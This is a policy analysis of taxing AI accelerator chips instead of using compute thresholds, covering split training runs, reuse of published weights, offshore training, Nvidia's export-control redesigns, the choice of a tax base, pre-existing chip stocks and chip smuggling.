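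A notch affects a developer more strongly when the duties cost more. Suppose a developer has no duties if it stops training at 10^26 FLOP, but must spend $3 million on compliance if it continues to 1.02 × 10^26. At $2 per chip-hour, 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, so the extra 2% costs another $2.8 million. Compliance raises the cost of continuing to $5.8 million, and many developers would stop. If the chip tax replaced the threshold, the extra 2% would add $250,000 in tax, so continuing would cost about $3.05 million. The tax still gives the developer a reason to train a slightly smaller model, but that reason is no stronger at 10^26 than at any other size.

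Let f(C) be the charge on a run of C operations. Splitting a run into parts of C₁ and C₂ operations lowers the charge when f(C₁) + f(C₂) is less than f(C₁ + C₂). If a rule applies to each part separately and its duties cost $3 million, two parts of 6 × 10^25 operations incur no charge, while one run of 1.2 × 10^26 incurs the full $3 million. The developer therefore gains if arranging the split costs less than $3 million. A flat chip tax charges $7.5 million for each part and $15 million for the whole, so the developer saves nothing by splitting and must cover any added expense.

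This result comes more from the flat rate than from the tax being on hardware. A government that wanted to spare small companies might charge $5,000 each for a company's first 10,000 chips and $50,000 for every chip after that. A company with 32,000 chips would owe $1.15 billion, while four companies with 8,000 chips each would owe $160 million in total. A developer would therefore save almost $1 billion by spreading its chips over four companies, if the tax authority regarded them as separate. The government would then need the same rules about affiliates and common ownership that thresholds need.

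Real tax proposals often contain lines of this kind. The American tariff exempts chips "for use by startups", which requires someone to decide when a company is no longer a startup. Democratic senators Mark Warner and Ron Wyden have proposed denying certain AI data centres full expensing, which lets companies deduct the whole cost of equipment in the year they buy it. The Tax Foundation objects that this would "draw arbitrary lines" around which companies and investments qualify. By contrast, an energy excise like Warren's would treat split training much as a chip tax does, provided it had one rate and no minimum size.

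Bunching of models just below a compute threshold could in principle show whether developers are already avoiding it. British officials could look for bunching in many thousands of house sales, each with a recorded price. But only a few dozen models are near or above 10^26 FLOP, and outsiders' estimates of their compute are often off by a factor of two, so a cluster just below the threshold would be almost impossible to see.

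### Building on existing models

A developer that builds on published weights pays tax only on the compute it adds. In the earlier example, firm A trained a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and firm B trained it further with 2.5 × 10^24. At the illustrative rate, A pays about $1.13 million and B about $310,000. The total is $1.44 million, the same as a single developer would pay for all of the training. Under the EU's one-third rule, by contrast, neither firm would normally have had the duties for models with systemic risk.

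A longer chain of modifiers gives the same result. If eight firms each in turn added a third of the compute used so far, taking A's model to about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, the firms in the chain would together bear about $11.3 million in tax. Nobody would have to decide which firm was responsible for the finished model.

In that sense the tax covers everything here, because someone has paid it on every operation. But a company can still get a powerful model while paying very little tax. If a thousand firms each build on A's weights, the only tax on the base model is the $1.13 million A paid, and each firm has a model that depends on far more compute than the firm itself paid tax on. That is the correct result if the tax is meant to charge for hardware, since nobody repeated A's run, but if it is meant to make dangerous models expensive, it fails for any model that someone has already published.

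The tax treats distillation similarly. In the earlier example, the tax would be $800,000 on the student's 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which include the teacher's answers, and $6.25 million on the teacher's 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that secretly trains the teacher itself and sells only the student would pay both amounts. This improves on the thresholds, which may leave the student with no duties. A company that distils another developer's model pays for the teacher only through the price of its answers, and the developer may set that price well below full cost.

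The tax also makes reuse slightly more attractive. B saves about $12.6 million in rental costs, at $2 per chip-hour, by not repeating A's training, and the tax adds $1.13 million to that saving. This 9% increase would hardly change how often companies build on one another's models.

### Buying and using chips abroad

Moving the chips to another country is the only kind of splitting that can avoid a chip tax, and it works only against some versions of the tax. An American import tax, for example, applies when a chip enters the United States. A Californian developer could avoid it by having chips shipped straight from Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia, or by renting chips that are already there. The EU's AI Act and SB 53 would normally still count the training done on those chips toward their compute thresholds.

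A tax on all chips at manufacture would apply wherever the buyer is. The table compares the two for a model that takes 1.15 × 10^26 FLOP, at $5,000 per chip. It assumes that the chips come from a factory outside the United States and that buyers bear the whole tax.

| How the developer arranges the training | Tax on imports to the United States | Tax on all chips at manufacture |
|---|---|---|
| One run in one American building | $14.4 million | $14.4 million |
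| Four stages in the United States | $14.4 million | $14.4 million |
| Three American cloud providers | $14.4 million | $14.4 million |
| Many American sites, a third as efficient | $43.1 million | $43.1 million |
| Adding 2.5 × 10^25 in the United States to an American model of 9 × 10^25 | $3.1 million, after $11.3 million on the original | $3.1 million, after $11.3 million on the original |
| The same, but the original developer trained abroad | $3.1 million, after nothing on the original | $3.1 million, after $11.3 million on the original |
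| 6 × 10^25 in the United States and 5.5 × 10^25 abroad | $7.5 million | $14.4 million |
| The whole run abroad | Nothing | $14.4 million |

American firms already build on foreign models. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and added 85% of the total compute itself, so an American import tax would have applied to at most that 85%.

Opponents of AI taxes most often object that developers would train abroad. In *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, an article for the think tank ITIF, Ostertag (2026) argues that a tax on computing power would "drive investment abroad". Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told Roll Call that if the government taxes AI, "you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere". At the illustrative rate, however, a developer would save only $14.4 million by moving a run that costs about $160 million. Differences in electricity prices, or a few weeks' delay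 in connecting a new site, could easily outweigh that. For a site with 700,000 H100s, the saving would be $3.5 billion, enough to influence where a company builds.

*Trump wants to ban US companies from building overseas data centers* (Morales, 2026) describes Trump's "tremendous tax" on data centres abroad as an alternative to a ban. If it became law, this tax would partly close the gap in an import tax, but not for developers that rent from foreign companies.

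A tax at manufacture would be simpler to collect, because so few companies make these chips. According to Reason, TSMC alone makes 90% of the advanced chips used for AI, and it makes them outside the United States. But the American government can't tax a factory in Taiwan. Taiwan could impose the tax itself and collect revenue from AI developers all over the world, but it would risk losing orders to factories elsewhere and angering Washington. It has instead been negotiating to lower taxes on its chips. In January 2026 it agreed a deal that lets Taiwanese companies building chip factories in the United States import 2.5 times their planned American capacity duty-free during construction.

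The current American tariff nearly reverses the usual pattern. The Californian developer pays nothing if it trains at home, because chips for American data centres are exempt. It also pays nothing if its chips go straight from Taiwan to Malaysia. It pays only if it brings the chips into the United States before sending them abroad.

### How much a tax would slow developers

A tax that developers can't avoid by splitting may still make little difference to them. A training run the size of Grok 4's would incur about $63 million in tax at the illustrative rate. A site's 700,000 chips would cost $21 billion before tax, at an assumed $30,000 each, so the $3.5 billion in tax would raise their price by a sixth. The site's total cost would rise by a smaller proportion, since a data centre also needs buildings, networks and electricity.

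If the tax raises the price of compute from $2 to $2.18 an hour, a developer with a fixed budget can afford about 8% less compute. Training compute at the frontier has been growing fivefold a year, and at that rate the developer would be delayed by roughly 19 days. The delay happens once, because growth then continues from the lower level.

To delay the frontier by a year, the tax would have to raise the price of compute fivefold, to $10 an hour. That would take a tax of about $224,000 per chip, more than seven times the chip's assumed price. These figures depend on developers keeping their budgets fixed. A developer that expected large profits might spend more, which would shorten the delay, while one already struggling to raise money might spend less.

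Income tax rules would reduce the effect of a chip tax for some companies. The federal corporate tax rate is 21%, and Leddy explains in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that companies can currently deduct the whole cost of data-centre equipment immediately. If a chip tax counts as part of that cost, a profitable company gets back $1,050 of every $5,000 it pays in chip tax. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they aren't profitable, so they would have to wait for that benefit. The chip tax would therefore be a bigger burden for them than for Google or Meta, unless they rented from a profitable cloud company that passed on the saving.

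A higher rate would have more effect, although it is hard to tell how much of that effect would be slower AI development and how much would be relocation. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, opposes ending the tariff's exemption for data centres. Stan reports the CCIA's estimate that under the full 25% duty the economy would lose $90 billion a year and 243,000 jobs, and roughly $450 billion of planned capacity would be "cancelled, delayed, or built elsewhere". That is about a sixth of the $2.7 trillion that McKinsey expects companies to spend on American data centres between 2025 and 2030. As an industry group, the CCIA has an incentive to choose a high estimate. Only the cancellations and delays would slow AI development, because capacity built elsewhere could train the same models.

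### Harmless uses and dangerous models

The tax applies to every use of a chip, and running a popular model can take far more chips than training it. If a company used 2,500 chip lifetimes to train a model and 10,000 to run it, four fifths of its tax would come from running the model. It would pay the same tax if it used as many chip lifetimes on a harmless model, or on work that involved no training at all.

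Economists who oppose the tax regard this as its main fault. Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, lists drug discovery, weather forecasting, fraud detection and medical imaging among the work that would become more expensive. He relies on the Diamond–Mirrlees theorem, which says that under certain conditions a government should leave production as efficient as possible and tax the output. On this view, a tax on chips is worse than a tax on the services people buy, because it leads firms to change how they produce things to use fewer chips. Brookings' *Future tax policy*, by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, makes the same distinction between final services and productive capital. Albrecht quotes their comparison of a compute tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution".

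Costs can also accumulate because a tax on an input passes from one firm to the next, according to a Cato Institute passage reproduced in the International Center for Law & Economics' *Brian Albrecht Cited in Cato Institute Article on AI Tax Proposals*. The final price then depends on how many firms along the way used AI, which is unrelated to anyone's ability to pay or to the harm the product does.

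These are good objections to a chip tax meant to raise money. They are weaker against one meant to reduce a danger, because economists generally accept taxes on inputs that cause harm, such as coal. But chips are a poor proxy for the danger. Burning a tonne of coal releases about the same amount of carbon dioxide wherever it happens, while an hour of chip time may go into a weather forecast or a model that can attack computer networks.

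Refunds for harmless uses would reduce the damage, but they would bring back the problem the tax was supposed to avoid. Officials would have to check what each chip was doing, and a company could claim the refund for a chip it used at night to train a language model. The American tariff already requires this kind of judgement because it has separate exemptions for research, consumer products and civil industry.

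Paying the tax also does not oblige a developer to do anything about safety. A developer that pays $12.5 million in chip tax takes on none of the duties that come with crossing a compute threshold, and the government learns only that someone bought chips.

### The case for a rule that ignores training runs

Supporters could reply that a chip tax is useful precisely because it treats every kind of splitting the same. The tax authority would need to count chips leaving a few factories or passing through customs. It wouldn't have to decide whether discarded synthetic data was a failed experiment, whether a modifier had used a third of the original compute, or which of several companies had made a model. Nor would it have to rely on a developer's compute estimate being accurate to within 30%. The tax would also apply to experiments that the EU leaves out of its compute total, because those use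 chips too.

Chips are also easier to count than most other things governments might tax. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* quotes a warning about token taxes that "if you can't identify the base of a tax, you're in trouble". A developer can change the number of tokens it owes tax on, without changing the service, by changing how its model cuts up text, but it can't change how many chips it has bought.

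The reply is convincing if the aim is to raise money or make all large-scale computing a little more expensive, but much weaker if it is to have someone test the most powerful models. Testing requires a judgement about which models to test, and the tax is applied without one.

A government could adopt both a chip tax and a threshold, but the tax wouldn't remove the reason to split training. The developer that saves $3 million by staying just below 10^26 FLOP would still save $3 million after paying tax on its chips. The tax would make any method of splitting that wastes chip time about 9% more expensive, which might deter developers from dispersing a run over many sites. It wouldn't deter them from using an extra contract, a new stage or a change of owner, because none of those needs more chips.

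The tax could help more through the records it requires. To collect it, officials would need a record of each chip's manufacture, first sale or import. These records could be the start of the chip registry that Rahman and MIRI recommend, but they wouldn't be enough, because the company that pays the tax is often not the one that ends up using the chip.

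## How a chip tax could itself be avoided

A chip tax has to specify which chips count as AI accelerators, although it doesn't have to define a training run. Phones, laptops and games consoles also contain processors that can do some of the same arithmetic as an H100. Chipmakers and their customers can change a chip's design, price or delivery date to reduce the tax, much as developers can rearrange training to stay below a compute threshold.

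### Nvidia's chips for China

American export controls provide the best evidence of how chipmakers respond to such a definition. The October 2022 rule restricted sales to China of chips that had a total processing performance (speed times bits per operation) of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 only just met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The H100 easily exceeded both.

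Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 that had links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second but did the arithmetic for AI just as fast. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 28,000 A800s in the last quarter of 2022, when the rule came out, and that by the end of 2023 it had sold about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s.

In October 2023 the U.S. government dropped link speed from the measure and added "performance density", a chip's total processing performance divided by its area in square millimetres. According to CSET, Nvidia had designed its chips for China around the link speed limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the density measure was meant to "preempt future workarounds". The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that buyers could otherwise have used several smaller chips in place of one restricted chip. According to the trade publication Export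 Compliance Daily, the new rule also covered chips with a total processing performance of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a total processing performance of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just below these limits. It performs about 15% as many operations per second as an H100, which gives it a score of roughly 2,370. It is a cut-down H100 with the same 814 square millimetres of silicon, so its density is about 2.9. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 963,000 H20s in 2024.

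The H20 was a much worse bargain than the A800 or H800. An H20 cost about $12,000 and an H100 about $25,000, but it took $80,000 worth of H20s to match one H100's arithmetic. Chinese companies bought H20s because they had few legal alternatives, and because the H20 has more fast memory than the H100, which helps when running finished models. The United States restricted the H20 in April 2025 and relented in July, but China then restricted imports. The market research firm TrendForce reports that the chip later brought in only $50 million in a quarter.

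A modest tax would encourage redesigns like the A800 but not ones like the H20. If a $5,000 tax had applied only to chips with fast links, A800s and H800s would have been exempt from about $1.2 billion in tax, and their buyers would have lost only some link speed. But few developers would train on H20s to avoid the tax, since an H100 would cost $30,000 with the tax. The definition of a taxable chip should therefore depend on the arithmetic that buyers pay for. Link speed is a particularly poor test now that low-communication training makes slow links easier to tolerate.

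### Charging by chip, by price or by performance

A government could tax chips at a fixed amount per chip, a percentage of the price, or an amount per unit of performance. The table compares a flat $5,000 tax with a 20% tax on price, which is also $5,000 on an H100. The last two columns show the tax on enough chips to match one H100's arithmetic performance. The prices and performance figures are Epoch AI's estimates.

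| Chip | Price | Arithmetic compared with an H100 | Tax at $5,000 per chip | Tax at 20% of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | $25,000 | 100% | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| AMD MI300X | $12,500 | 132% | $3,800 | $1,900 |
| Google TPU v6e | $4,100 | 93% | $5,400 | $900 |
| Google TPU v5e | $2,700 | 20% | $25,200 | $2,700 |
| Nvidia H20 | $12,000 | 15% | $33,400 | $16,000 |

A charge on performance, set to cost $5,000 for an H100, would be $5,000 in every row.

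A flat charge per chip rewards making fewer, larger chips. Google's TPU v5e would incur five times as much tax as an H100 for the same arithmetic, giving Google a strong reason to stop making chips that small. The law would also have to define what counts as one chip. Nvidia's B200 joins two pieces of silicon in one package, and the start-up Cerebras sells a processor with more than fifty times the area of an H100.

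The flat charge would also lose much of its effect over time. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* finds that performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. After five years at that rate, a $5,000 charge would add only a tenth as much to the cost of each operation. The price of computing falls more slowly, halving about every two and a half years, so a charge that began at 20% of a chip's price would be about 8% after five years. Lawmakers could prevent this by raising the charge as chips improve.

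A tax set as a percentage of the price would keep pace without adjustment, but companies could reduce it by invoicing chips at lower prices. In the table, the tax on Google's TPU v6e is less than a fifth of the tax on an H100 for the same arithmetic. This is partly because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* values Google's chips at what Google pays suppliers such as Broadcom, whereas the H100's price includes Nvidia's profit. A company that sells chips together with networking equipment, software and support could also charge less for the chips and more for everything else.

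American tax officials have rules for similar problems with other goods. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Use by manufacturer or importer considered sale* page lists rules on which charges belong in a taxable price, and on a "constructive" price that can replace the invoiced one. From 2013 to 2015, for example, the United States taxed medical devices at 2.3% of their sale price under the U.S. Code. These rules would be harder to apply to AI chips, because a few companies design most of the chips and there may be no comparable sale between unrelated parties.

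A charge on performance avoids disputes over price and treats one large chip the same as several small ones with the same total performance. Its weakness is that it would need an exemption for ordinary electronics. If the law exempted chips that score below 2,400, a chip at the limit would owe about $760 and the H20 would owe nothing, so designers would aim for scores just below 2,400.

Taxing only the performance above 2,400 would remove the jump. But every chip would then have its own untaxed allowance, so buyers would pay less tax by using many small chips. The government could instead apply the exemption to the combined performance of all the AI chips in a server. It could also copy the 2023 export rule, which used a density test and required exporters to notify officials about some chips just below the limits.

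Peak performance is also an incomplete measure of how useful a chip is. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The measure of agent capacity includes memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. If the tax counted only arithmetic, chipmakers would have a reason to improve the parts it left out. Officials would need to revise the measure periodically, preferably in less than the year it took to replace the 2022 export limits.

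Even so, performance seems the best of the three bases for a tax meant to slow large-scale computing. Price may be adequate if the aim is only to raise money.

### Chips that companies design for themselves

A tax on the first sale of a chip could miss the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's chips make up much of the rest. Broadcom alone shipped about 800,000 of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. A tax of $5,000 per H100 equivalent would come to $10 billion on that quarter's shipments.

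American law already taxes some goods that their makers use instead of selling. Under *26 USC 4218*, a manufacturer or importer that uses a taxable article itself owes the tax "in the same manner as if such article were sold by him". If the tax depends on price, officials must use the price at which manufacturers or importers ordinarily sell "such or similar articles". The section covers only the manufacturers' excise taxes in its chapter, so Congress would have to put a chip tax there or repeat the rule elsewhere.

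Google and the tax authority could still disagree about what counts as similar. A 20% tax on a TPU v6e would be about $800 if it were based on what Google pays for the chip, but about $4,600, more than Google pays for the chip itself, if it were based on the price of an Nvidia chip with equal performance. Sales to outside customers would provide better evidence of the market price, and Broadcom planned to begin selling Google's chips to customers such as Anthropic (Epoch AI, 2026). Taxing a chip's performance instead of its price would avoid the disagreement.

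It may also be unclear which company counts as a chip's manufacturer. Google, for example, designs its chips with help from Broadcom, and TSMC fabricates them. Under federal excise regulations (eCFR), a customer that has goods made under contract counts as the manufacturer if it supplies the materials and owns both them and the finished article throughout. Without a specific rule on this, a chip tax would let companies write their contracts so that the taxable sale was the one with the lowest price. For chips from Taiwan, Congress could instead tax the importer, whether it sells the chips or uses them itself.

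### Chips inside servers

Many AI chips enter the United States inside finished servers, so a tax on chips imported separately would encourage companies to have servers assembled abroad. The export controls in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) avoid this gap by covering both advanced chips and computers that contain them, with specific entries for such products added to nine control categories.

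A tax could do the same by counting the chips in each server. This is simple if the tax is charged per chip or on performance, because the server's specifications show which chips it contains. A tax on price is harder, since the invoice may give one price for the whole server and the importer would want to attribute as little of it as possible to the chips. Taxing the whole server, as the computer equipment tax on Ramzanali's list might, would avoid that problem, but the tax would also fall on the memory, cooling and casing.

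A chip tax could require considerable paperwork. One company or trade group told the Bureau that the 2022 controls affected tens of millions of specific products, each of which needed some analysis or marking. The Bureau rejected a related complaint that only a few specialists could understand the controls, but it simplified them. A tax would also need a credit for chips that had already been taxed. Otherwise, a chip taxed on its own could be taxed again when it returned to the country in a server.

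### Chips bought before the tax begins

A tax on new chips leaves out those already in data centres. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were operating. The total had tripled in a year.

The world's AI compute has grown a lot since then. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the sites tracked by Epoch AI in July had the capacity of about 12 million H100s, or 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies a total of about 44 million, although some of those sites were still under construction. If the 2025 total had kept tripling each year, it would have reached about 35 million by July. A reasonable middle estimate is the equivalent of 40 million H100s. At 40% utilisation, they could perform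 about 5,000 training runs of 10^26 FLOP in a year.

The untaxed chips would soon provide only a small share of total computing power. If the total kept tripling each year, their share would fall to a third after one year and a ninth after two, even if none wore out. If the total doubled each year, their share would fall to an eighth after three years.

They would also become less useful for training the largest models. Among leading chips since 2017, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it. Most chips in use when the tax began would have been released at least a year earlier, so they would probably be used to train frontier models for another two or three years. They could train smaller models for longer, because Epoch AI puts a chip's typical lifespan at three to six years. Training a model at California's threshold will take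 only a small, ageing part of the stock.

Developers that rent chips might save little by choosing untaxed ones. Once the tax reduced purchases of new chips, computing power would be scarcer and the owners of old chips could charge more for them. Much of the benefit of avoiding the tax would therefore go to companies that already owned chips. Epoch AI found that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

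Companies could also buy chips before the tax took effect. The price of the same computing performance has been falling by about 2.3% a month. Ignoring interest and storage costs, buying eight months early to avoid a 20% tax would therefore roughly break even, and buying less than eight months early would save money. But AI companies already want more chips than they can get, so a coming tax would probably change who got the available chips more than how many the factories made, at least in the short term.

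A delay before the tax takes effect would matter even if nobody stockpiled chips. The computing power that chipmakers add each year has been growing about 2.5-fold annually, which implies sales of roughly 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Six months' notice would leave about half of that untaxed, almost as much as companies had bought in total by the end of 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security rejected a long delay for its export controls, saying that six months would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts. Congress can't pass a tax without warning, but it could apply the tax to all chips delivered after lawmakers introduced the bill.

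A tax on existing holdings would go further. There is a precedent in the floor-stocks taxes Congress has imposed when raising cigarette taxes, so that sellers couldn't profit from stock they already held. These taxes usually cover goods waiting for sale, though, and most AI chips are already in use. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States. A one-off tax of $5,000 per H100-equivalent on that share of the 40 million would raise about $144 billion, most of it from a few very large companies. A chip registry would help officials find the other owners.

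Such a tax would remove the windfall for existing owners and most of the reason to buy early. It would do little to slow training, because owners would have no reason to switch off their chips after paying. An annual charge on every working chip, unlike a one-time excise, would give owners a reason to retire the least useful ones.

### Smuggling

Companies could also evade the tax illegally by smuggling AI chips, as has happened on a large scale under export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's.

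Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling in two ways. The first began with the chips that prosecutors and journalists alleged had gone missing from legitimate supply chains, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted that total for false allegations and undetected cases. The second estimated how many chips Chinese dealers were selling. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000. The largest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that gets detected. Epoch AI assumed about 25%, partly because that is the detection rate found for tax evasion, and allowed for a range of 10% to 80%.

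Other estimates are broadly similar. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though it called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Trade statistics also point to smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

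The largest prosecution concerns servers made by the American company Super Micro Computer. According to *AI Chip Smuggling*, by the British research institute BISI, police arrested a co-founder and two colleagues in March 2026 over an alleged scheme to divert $2.5 billion of servers to China. Later that month, three other people were arrested over an order for 750 servers worth about $170 million. Megaspeed, the Singaporean company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, is under criminal investigation in the United States. Epoch AI cites reporting that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia could account for about 86,000. Courts have not yet ruled on most of these allegations.

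Evading a modest tax would be much less profitable than evading a ban. Epoch AI says smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a $25,000 chip may bring in an extra $12,500–25,000, which has to cover middlemen and the risk of arrest. Evading a $5,000 tax saves at most $5,000, and the buyer can always pay the tax instead, whereas a Chinese company has no legal way to buy a banned chip.

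The penalties needed to deter evasion are correspondingly smaller. If officials catch a quarter of evaders and make them pay both the tax and a fine, evading a $5,000 tax loses money on average when the fine exceeds $15,000 per chip. For a gain of $25,000, the fine would have to exceed $75,000. Large American cloud companies also have more to lose than a small trading firm. A developer that wants to avoid an import tax can usually do so legally by renting chips abroad.

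The history of the H20 supports this reasoning. Epoch AI cites a Financial Times report that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July 2025, while American restrictions on the H20 were in force. Grey-market demand seemed to fall when the United States lifted the restrictions. The Associated Press's *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department has approved sales of about 880,000 less advanced chips to Chinese buyers, so they now have more legal options.

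Measures against smuggling could also help enforce a tax. Nvidia said on 30 November that it would require some AI data centres outside the United States to use a tool that verifies the location and identity of their chips. *Taiwan weighs criminal ban on AI chip exports to all of China* (James, 2026) reported in June that Taiwan was considering rules that would let it prosecute the diversion of servers as a crime. Officials could also compare the customs records of exporting and importing countries, as Epoch AI did for Malaysia and China.

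The comparison with a ban holds only if the tax is modest. Delaying the frontier by a year might take a tax of $224,000, and evading it would save about nine times the highest premium Epoch AI reports for smuggled chips. A tax large enough to slow AI development substantially would therefore need to be enforced at least as strictly as the export controls, which smugglers have repeatedly evaded.
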